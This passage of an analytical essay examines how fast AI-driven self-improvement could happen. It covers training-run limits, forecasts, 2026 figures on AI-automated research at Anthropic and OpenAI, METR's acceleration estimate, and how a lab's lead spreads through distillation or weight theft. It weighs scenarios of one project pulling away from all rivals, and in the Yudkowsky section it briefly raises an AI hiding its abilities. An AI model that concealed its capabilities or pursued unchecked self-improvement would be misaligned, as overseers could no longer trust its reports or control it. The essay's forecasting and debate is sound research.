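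The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and learn more from the results. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But if the best models keep growing, tests on small models may become less informative, and the laboratory may need larger experiments to learn as much as before.

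### Algorithms that improve with scale

Chips may have contributed to past progress in a second way. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain by removing important innovations from a model one at a time. In small training runs, these innovations accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Other innovations described in the literature accounted for less than another 10-fold, so the total gain was below 100-fold.

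Much of the missing gain comes from algorithms that help more as models get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, which takes a larger training run.

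Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a single discovery can look like a steady flow of new ones if its benefit grows each year as laboratories add chips. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would not get that growing benefit. A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years means that efficiency doubled about every nine months, while a 100-fold gain over the same period means that it doubled about every 20 months. If the slower rate is the right one for a laboratory with fixed chips, estimates of the return to research based on the faster rate are more than double what they should be.

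That correction may be too large. The slower figure comes from small training runs, whereas a leading laboratory already has enough chips to use algorithms that work only at large scale. The figure also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Laboratories will probably keep adding chips during a take-off, although Cunningham and colleagues warn that electricity or capital could limit how many.

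### Training each generation from scratch

Even with plenty of experiments, a laboratory that trains each new model from scratch has to wait for the training run to finish. It can shorten the run by giving up some capability. In Eth and Davidson's example, a laboratory that makes training 30 times more efficient could use a factor of 3 to cut the training time to a third, and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model.

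If each run is shorter than the last by the same proportion, the total time is finite, as Ord's first condition requires. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. At 90 per cent, the limit is 20 months. Neither is a matter of weeks, since the first run alone takes two months.

Forethought estimates the delay from retraining in two ways, the first of which is theoretical. Its central estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the laboratory needs a sixth doubling to halve the length of the training run, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The delay is proportionally longer in an extreme scenario where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, because the laboratory then needs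 two doublings instead of one.

The second estimate comes from a simple simulation that starts when AI has just automated all of AI research. The table shows how many months pass before the equations reach infinity, depending on how quickly progress accelerates and how long the first training run takes.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
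|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times longer, much more than the 20 per cent in the theoretical estimate. The theoretical estimate assumes that the laboratory has already been shortening its training runs as AI took over more of the work, whereas in the simulation automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. Retraining therefore causes the most delay when the breakthrough is sudden.

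In a rough note, Forethought concludes that a complete software explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months, unless laboratories have already cut their training runs to about a month or can make large gains without retraining. One important assumption is that a laboratory can always finish a smaller training run sooner by spreading the work over more chips. If it can't, training runs would delay the explosion much more.

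Long training runs rule out a take-off that begins and ends within weeks, but a release could still surprise everyone else, because a laboratory can keep the intermediate models to itself. The long runs do give rivals time to make progress before that release.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden combine most of these limits in one forecast. They start from the laboratory with 900 times as much research labour, hold its chips constant, and simulate progress many times with different values for four uncertain inputs. They measure the result in years of overall AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024.

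| Progress from software alone | Chance of it happening within one year | Chance of it happening within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The first input is the immediate jump in the speed of software progress when AI systems start work as researchers. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They base this partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers imply a jump of about 10 times, and partly on a calculation. In the calculation, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by 2.8 times, and making each one think 30 times faster multiplies that by 5.5, which gives a jump of about 15 times. Faster thinking helps more than extra copies because it doesn't lead to duplicated work.

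The second input, the return to research, determines whether progress then keeps accelerating, which requires a value above 1. The median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The third is the distance to the limits of software, estimated at 6 to 16 factors of ten in efficiency. This estimate comes from comparing AI training with human learning, which may need about 10,000 times less computation, and then guessing how much better than a brain an algorithm could be. The fourth, how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, affects only how quickly progress speeds up or slows down.

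The first input alone allows a rough test of "weeks". Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent progress. If software progress became 8 times as fast with no new chips, overall progress would therefore be 4 times as fast, and three weeks would bring about 12 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace. At the top of their range, three weeks would bring about 11 months' worth. I think a gain that large could matter to competitors, but it requires the most extreme value they consider.

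Their forecast depends heavily on the disputes over chips. It assumes that σ is exactly 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Davidson and Houlden also reduced the return to research from 3 to 1.7 because a laboratory with fixed chips cannot look for algorithms at new scales, and then to 1.2 because easy improvements will run out. They based the first reduction on image recognition. If I use the figures from Gundlach and colleagues instead, the same steps give a return of just under 1, and progress would slow down after the initial jump. Ten years of progress in one year would then be much less likely, but three might still be possible because much of that progress can come from the jump itself.

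Adding retraining to the simulation hardly changes the results. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually, with a higher return and more room for improvement at the start. This raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32 per cent. They regard the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Eth and Davidson put the probability that progress would keep accelerating if the hardware stayed fixed at between 30 and 60 per cent.

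Older forecasts included much faster take-offs. According to Davidson and Houlden, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered it plausible in 2014 that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, and in 2013 Yudkowsky had allowed for seconds. Both wrote before large language models, when it was easier to imagine an AI improving itself by rewriting its own code, without a long training run for each improvement.

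### Improvements that take days

Some improvements still work much like that. A laboratory can change a model's scaffold (the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to divide up its work) and test the new version the same day. It can also rewrite the model's instructions, or compress the model so that the same chips run more copies. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, has usually taken much less time than pretraining. Eth and Davidson expect laboratories to do more of this kind of research if chips and training time hold them back, and Forethought accepts that such research could allow a very fast take-off without retraining.

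Ord doubts that these loops can go far by themselves. A model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may find some improvements, but the model inside stays the same. Suppose a perfect scaffold would make a certain model five times as productive, and each day of work closes half of the remaining gap. Productivity rises from 1 to 3 on the first day and to 4 on the second. By the end of the week it is 4.97, and another year of daily cycles would add almost nothing. Compression has a limit too, since a model that stores each of its numbers in 16 bits can shrink at most 16-fold, to one bit per number.

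Fine-tuning has more room for improvement because it changes the model itself. Davidson and Houlden raise their estimate of research returns by almost half for improvements made after pretraining, but warn that the gains may diminish quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Eth and Davidson note that fine-tuning has come to take longer as laboratories rely on it for new capabilities. Its duration is therefore less likely to remain only days as it contributes more.

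Fast loops can also speed up slow ones. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that discovered algorithms which reduced a language model's training time by 1 per cent. Halving the training time would take about 69 such discoveries. If AI could keep making one a day, and each still cut the remaining time by 1 per cent, then after about ten weeks a three-month training run would take six weeks.

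## What the laboratories' own records show

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their research AI does. Most of these figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent work, or come from tests where a person had already chosen the problem. There is much less evidence on whether the models are improving faster, and the best of it comes from the eleven weeks METR spent inside Anthropic.

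### From more code to more research

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80 per cent figure covers only production code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, including scripts and experimental code.

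The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so Claude did not save Anthropic four years of work.

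Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, estimates how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. In his simplest model, total output rises by a factor of M^β, where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researchers get 2.8 times as much done, even if AI helps only with code.

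This result hardly changes with σ, which here measures how easily code can replace other research work.

| σ | Code per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If σ is low, extra code is of little use without more thinking and writing, so researchers spend less of their day coding and put the time they save into everything else. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast. If σ is high, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up is enough.

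The quality of the code matters more. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although this estimate comes from only ten people. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same extent, the real increase is 4.4 times instead of eight. Kwa also adjusts for AI helping less with the most important code, which lowers the gain in total output to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. His overall estimate is about 2.5 times.

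When researchers' output rises, research speeds up by less, because it also needs chips. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. A 2.5-fold increase in output then makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold increase. If labour counts for a third of research effort, as assumed earlier, the same 2.5-fold increase makes research only about 1.4 times as fast.

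### How much faster staff think they are

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should leave out most of the optional extra work. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

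According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

People can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Models have improved greatly since then. The technical workers in METR's 2026 survey claimed much smaller gains than Anthropic's staff, but METR could not check their estimates with a new trial because too many developers were unwilling to work without AI.

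METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail in the questions. A further problem with the 12-fold figure is that it comes partly from informal polls on Slack, the office messaging service, and covers users of the best model, who may be the people it helps most.

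### Tests with a fixed goal

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

This is good evidence that the models have improved, since they all start from the same code. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient that code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve's saving on a real language model was only 1 per cent. The newsletter therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cut the training time of a small model by about 43 per cent in a similar test, making training 1.75 times as fast.

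Anthropic has also tested Claude on an unsolved research problem, which is whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero matched the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and 100 per cent matched that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

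The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A score lets agents try many ideas and keep whatever works. A laboratory has no such score when it decides what to study next year. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

In *RSI Arena*, researchers gave ten AI agents a base model and a budget for experiments, and all ten turned the model into a working assistant. As therandomarchivist reports, GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median 76 per cent of the gap to a reference assistant. These results show that agents can carry out a whole stage of model development, but not that they can advance the frontier, since the reference assistant already existed.

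### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic tested research judgement with 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared that suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

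Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision, so these numbers do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If one decision in ten were poor, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be better about a quarter of the time overall. Its suggestions could still help a researcher who knew when to take them.

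A benchmark called TasteVal also measures judgement about experiments, and therandomarchivist gives two rates of progress for it. Performance recently doubled about every three months on a measure based on computing power for experiments. It doubled every 14.6 months on a stricter measure, the quality of the final result for a fixed budget. Over a year, the first rate gives a 16-fold improvement. The second, which matters more to a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, gives less than a twofold one.

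### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a target it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company chose both the definition and the measurements. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

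The intern still needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Anthropic reports a 76 per cent success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks in May, and counts a session as a success only if Claude needed no correction. The two companies sort tasks differently, and Claude judged Anthropic's sessions, so Anthropic's better figure may not mean that Claude needs less help.

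By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a one-hour job adds a full day to the total.

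The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research computing power that goes to internal coding has a similar weakness. A rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent can produce that growth, which measures how much computing power agents use rather than what they discover. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had more chips by then. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

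OpenAI also rates its models for AI self-improvement, one of three categories of dangerous capability in its *Preparedness Framework*. In July, none of its new models reached the "High" threshold, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. TheZvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Astra is the first model with this rating that OpenAI has released to customers. The rating measures what the model can do, not how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

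### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads rather than assists. According to its September index, that share rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, though "leading" still means working under human supervision. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, according to therandomarchivist.

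The change is large even if the exact percentages are unreliable. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so a new model that judged AI contributions more generously could raise the score. The index also does not show whether Claude leads the most important quarter of the work. Claude could lead thousands of routine jobs while people make the few decisions that determine how good the next model is.

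About 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. That is three times the number in the earlier example of a laboratory with 10,000 AI researchers, yet Anthropic has not had an intelligence explosion. These agents cannot do a researcher's whole job, as each copy in that example could.

### Whether the models improve faster

If AI is speeding up research substantially, the models should be improving faster than before. To test this, METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

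The 1.9-fold acceleration comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figure compares the growth in scores since October 2025 with the earlier rate, and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At this pace, Anthropic would make about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year, and just under six weeks' worth in three weeks. This pace gives a serious advantage over a year but is not enough to ruin a competitor within a month.

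The interval understates the uncertainty, because other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts how well the result applies to more complex work.

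METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This partly answers the objection that Anthropic was simply buying more chips, although chips are also used to run experiments and the AI researchers themselves. AI's share of the acceleration is much less certain. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within the METR team.

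Anthropic's estimates rose during the year. In April, the system card for Mythos Preview said the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI, and came mostly from engineering, not research judgement. In August, the company's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. That version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. TheZvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

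Separating the acceleration due to AI from the total resolves some of this disagreement. By the earlier calculation, AI's contribution is about 1.7 times, less than a doubling, so METR's estimate and Anthropic's caution could both be right. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concludes from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

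The same 1.7 can also be used to check the staff estimates. Under Greenblatt's formula, it corresponds to researchers getting about 2.7 times as much done, close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5. If they were getting 12 times as much done, research would be almost four times as fast under the formula. METR's figure is an average over a year and the 12-fold figure describes the end of it, which could explain some of the gap. Staff probably also overestimate either how much AI helps them or how much their extra output adds to the next model.

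### A bend that outsiders can hardly see

Anthropic's capability trend has probably steepened since October 2025, but the public evidence for this is weaker. TheZvi notes that the estimated acceleration was about 1.7 times before METR added the newest internal models. The released models alone are still consistent with a single jump at Mythos, which one unusually large model could cause without any help from AI researchers.

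The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. If each helped to build the next, a generation would now take one to two months. But the dates may be close together only because the training schedules overlapped.

METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Google has made similar claims, but there is less evidence for them. According to therandomarchivist, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected further acceleration. If so, AI has begun to speed up AI development at Google as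 well as at Anthropic.

Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, a rival could gain a good deal from a written description of Anthropic's methods, even without access to its models.

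## How one firm's lead over its rivals grows and how it is lost

The third claim behind "obsolete within weeks" is that rivals cannot follow. This depends on how big the lead is, how long it lasts and how quickly knowledge gets out. If McCandlish is right that a written account of Anthropic's methods would help others go faster, then part of Anthropic's lead depends on secrecy.

A lead is the time between one laboratory reaching a capability and the next one reaching it. The same lead can mean a small or an enormous gap in capability, depending on how fast both laboratories are improving. If capability grows G-fold each year and the follower is t years behind on the same path, the leader is G^t times as capable. "Capability" here means any quantity that can be meaningfully compared as a ratio, such as algorithmic efficiency.

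| Growth in capability per year | Gap with a six-month lead | Gap with a one-month lead | Lead needed for a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 1.1 times | 25 months |
| 30 times | 5.5 times | 1.3 times | 8 months |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 1.8 times | 4 months |

A follower six months behind reaches the leader's present level in six months, however fast the growth. A leader with a 32-fold advantage has a far better product than one with a 1.7-fold advantage, but no more time to sell it before a rival offers the same thing. By then the leader will have a newer product, which helps only if customers need more than the older one can do. So the lead matters only if the firm uses it within those six months, for example to sign long contracts, buy chips or speed up its own research.

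### What widens a lead

A firm can extend its lead by using the revenue from a better model to buy chips and train a still better one. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and point out that it can describe a single AI firm as well as a whole economy. One growing firm can buy more chips and data without raising their prices much, and the researchers consider it obvious that this is already happening.

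Their equations give a rough estimate of the loop's strength. The part that runs through training would sustain an acceleration by itself if each extra ECI point raised the firm's revenue by more than about 15 per cent. The threshold for research effort is the same, because both figures come from the same relationship between computing power and ECI scores. Revenue at AI firms has typically tripled each year. If better models caused all of that growth, and they improved by 15 points a year, each point would raise revenue by about 7.6 per cent, and the loop would have about half the strength it needs. On the same assumptions, a firm whose revenue grew tenfold a year would be almost exactly at the threshold.

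These estimates are probably too high, because revenue also grows when customers find new uses for models they already have. But the strengths of the loops add together, as in the earlier example of software and chips. Adding about 0.5 for revenue to the estimate of about 0.4 for research from METR's figures gives about 0.9. That is close to the threshold of one, even without counting the chips the firm buys for experiments with its revenue. The revenue loop is slow, though, because the firm has to win customers, collect their money and wait for a data centre.

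The loop also favours the leader less than it seems to, because laboratories still pay for most of their spending with outside investment. A rival with little revenue can therefore keep up for as long as investors believe in it. A visible lead attracts investors and staff, but it also shows everyone else what is worth funding.

A larger share of the world's chips gives a more direct advantage. By the same relationship, twice as much training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, or three to four months of progress at 15 points a year. Ten times as much adds about a year of progress. Part of this benefit may come from better algorithms, since newer models have usually had those as well as more compute.

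Laboratories with equal numbers of chips can also use them differently. Suppose two firms each have 100 units of computing power, and one uses 60 to serve customers while the other uses 30. The second has 70 units left for research and training, against 40 for the first. If all of it went into training, the difference would give the second firm a lead of about three months. But the first firm's customers are paying for next year's chips, so the second can keep this up only with patient investors or another source of income.

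Rivals may be unable to catch up by spending more if electricity or building permits run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations hurt a follower with too few data centres more than they hurt a leader that plans to expand.

A laboratory can also keep its best model to itself. Its researchers then have a better assistant than anyone else's, and rivals cannot study it. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI restricted only the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, which protects a lead in that field but lets rivals study the rest of the model. A restriction keeps rivals out equally well whether its purpose is to prevent misuse or to make a profit.

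A laboratory that withholds a model gives up revenue that would have bought more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues expect even small obstacles to release to slow this revenue loop. The laboratory can recover some of the money by using the model in its own business instead of selling access. It gains most from withholding when its research loop is strong and its revenue loop is weak, or when a few months of private use are enough to produce the next model. The three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained by October 2026 show that a laboratory can train successive generations privately, but not that each one made the next much better.

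### How the knowledge gets out

A rival can catch up without repeating the leader's work. Suppose a laboratory has 20 plausible changes to its training method, tests them one at a time for two weeks each, and finds that only the last one works. That takes 40 weeks. Someone who was there can tell a competitor in one sentence which change worked, and the competitor can then test it in two weeks without the laboratory's code or model.

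Knowledge can reach a rival through several channels, and keeping the best model inside blocks only some of them.

| Channel | What the rival gains | Effect of withholding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A method, and evidence that it works | None, unless the laboratory also stops publishing |
| Staff moves | Methods, failed experiments, judgement about what to try | None |
| A model's outputs | Examples on which to train its own model | Blocks most of it |
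| Theft | The model itself, or the code that trained it | Little |
| Shared suppliers | Better chips, data or tools | Little |
| Independent discovery | The same idea, found again | Small delay, since there is less to show what is possible |

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. A rival sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can copy a skill this way without learning how the first laboratory produced it, so it gets closer to the released model but learns less about how to build the next one. A laboratory can make distillation harder by limiting how many questions each customer can ask or by hiding the model's reasoning.

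A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, gets the whole model at once. If the rival has enough chips to run it, the leader no longer has an advantage from that model. But the theft doesn't give the rival the training methods, staff and chips needed to build later models. If the leader produces a new generation every one or two months, the rival will soon fall behind again unless it can also use the stolen model to do research.

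Suppliers can pass on progress without revealing secrets. A chip company that designs a better processor for one laboratory will usually want to sell it to the others. Likewise, a training data company such as Surge AI or Scale AI that has learned to write harder exercises for one customer can write similar ones for the next, unless the contract forbids it.

These channels limit how long a lead lasts more than how large it becomes. Suppose everything a laboratory learns reaches its rivals after six months and they can use it immediately. No lead can then last longer than six months. If capability triples each year, rivals using six-month-old knowledge can build a model 58 per cent as capable as the leader's. If capability grows a thousandfold each year, the same delay limits them to a model only 3 per cent as capable.

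How long a lead lasts therefore depends partly on whether leaks speed up along with research. A stolen file arrives in hours. An engineer who moves to a rival still has to resign, perhaps wait out a notice period, and persuade new colleagues, and none of that gets faster because AI is writing the code. Independent discovery would speed up if the rivals also had AI researchers, perhaps a great deal if those systems had learned from the same public research and tended to suggest the same experiments.

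### Hanson's secretive toolmaker

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued in 2008 about whether one project could pull away from everyone else. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that can be used to improve one another, keeps nearly all the improvements for its own toolmakers, and continues in private until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. This resembles the scenario of a laboratory that makes other firms obsolete. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance.

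The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team produced a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with video conferencing and email. Engelbart foresaw much of the future of computing long before others did, yet his tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at making tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements that build up among many builders and users.

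Hanson then listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap tends to be larger when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to be smaller when information leaks, competitors share standards, or they depend on each other for supplies. He thought that farming and industry had produced less unequal outcomes than earlier transitions mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

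Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added several more, including "recursivity", which he considered especially important. This is how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its structure. Engelbart's tools helped his researchers but didn't change their brains. Yudkowsky thought human culture, science and writing had the same limit, because nobody could redesign the brain they depended on. An AI that understood its own design could improve the system that was making the improvements. Past growth rates would then be a poor guide to future growth, because the process that produced them would have changed.

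Hanson answered that being able to rewrite one's own design does not bring the wisdom to rewrite it well. He also countered that farming probably led to writing, not the other way round. In *Two draft papers* (2006), he had already argued that isolated self-improvement would require knowledge production to become far more effective and sharing knowledge inside the AI to be vastly easier than sharing it with outsiders. A person shares ideas within their own head much more easily than with other people, yet most innovation still comes from ideas that pass between people, so a modest advantage in internal sharing would not be enough.

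That comparison fits a single mind better than it fits a large laboratory in 2026. In a laboratory with tens of thousands of agents, one agent can put a result in a shared store that all the others can read within seconds, while a competitor may wait months to learn it from a paper or a new recruit. Hanson's condition required an enormous advantage because one mind contributes so little to innovation overall. A firm that did a fifth of the world's AI research would need a much smaller advantage.

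### Which predictions have held up

A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compares the two men's predictions with what happened over the next 15 years or so. Yudkowsky expected a fast local take-off to last weeks or hours. Nobody can score that prediction until such a take-off happens, so the review looks at the assumptions behind it.

Yudkowsky expected progress to stay local partly because he thought AI systems would be too different to share improvements. In 2008, almost every project had its own design, so an advance in one would be hard to transfer to another. Hanson predicted that designs would converge, as they usually do when a technology matures, and according to the review he was clearly right. Most leading systems now use neural networks, very often transformers, and an improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text. When two models share a design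 and training data, engineers can sometimes combine them by averaging their weights.

Yudkowsky also thought algorithms mattered far more than computing power, and estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. Since then, much of the progress in AI has relied on rapid growth in computing power, which the review counts in Hanson's favour. It credits Yudkowsky for dismissing Cyc, an attempt to build AI by entering facts by hand that Hanson considered promising, and for expecting AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains. Overall, the review puts Hanson somewhat ahead.

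These results are weaker evidence about a firm's lead than they appear. Shared designs let a competitor use an improvement it knows about, but they don't ensure that it will find out. Laboratories published their important methods for much of the period, so the record shows little about what happens when they stop. The importance of computing power makes a sudden take-off by a small project less likely, but it also restricts the race to the few firms that can afford the chips. A race among five large firms fits neither Yudkowsky's scenario of a single project nor Hanson's of a broad economy of toolmakers.

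### Christiano and the weaker systems that come first

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Christiano expected world output, which currently doubles about every 25 years, to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Annual growth would therefore rise from roughly 3 per cent to 19 per cent, which people would notice, before it reached 100 per cent.

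His main argument is that before anyone can build an extremely useful system, someone can build a slightly worse one that is still very useful. Companies look hard for ways to improve their systems, so they are unlikely to miss a simple change that would make their product ten times better.

If Christiano is right, a leader's rivals can see from weaker systems where progress is heading, and revenue from those systems can pay for the next attempt. No single organisation would control the outcome, whereas in a sudden take-off, whoever had the first powerful system might control everything that followed.

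Yudkowsky gave several reasons why useful precursors might have little effect on the economy. Regulators could keep a self-driving car off the road long after it worked. An AI could hide its abilities. Progress that looks smooth on one measure could also cross an important threshold suddenly. If a system's effective IQ tripled every year, hardly anyone would notice the rise from 5 to 15, but the rise from 66 to 200 would change everything. He compared this to the evolution of humans from apes, where a fairly small change in the brain eventually led to spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting apes for the ability to invent technology, whereas AI companies do select for usefulness. The summary compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales jump overnight when it finally does, but a company that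 cared about profit would not have waited years to set one up.

Neither Christiano's position nor Yudkowsky's settles whether one firm could pull away from its rivals. Christiano's forecast is about the whole economy, which could grow steadily while one laboratory kept a much better model to itself. His mechanism works against such a gap only if firms sell the weaker systems or competitors can build them too. It also fails in the case that worried Yudkowsky, where the next threshold matters much more than all the earlier ones. Christiano put the chance of a fast take-off at about one in three.

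The evidence on self-improvement from 2026 fits his account better so far. He expected AI that was mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that was great at it. That intermediate stage would look like a laboratory where AI has sped up research by about 1.7 times but people still choose most of the questions.

### Kokotajlo's correction

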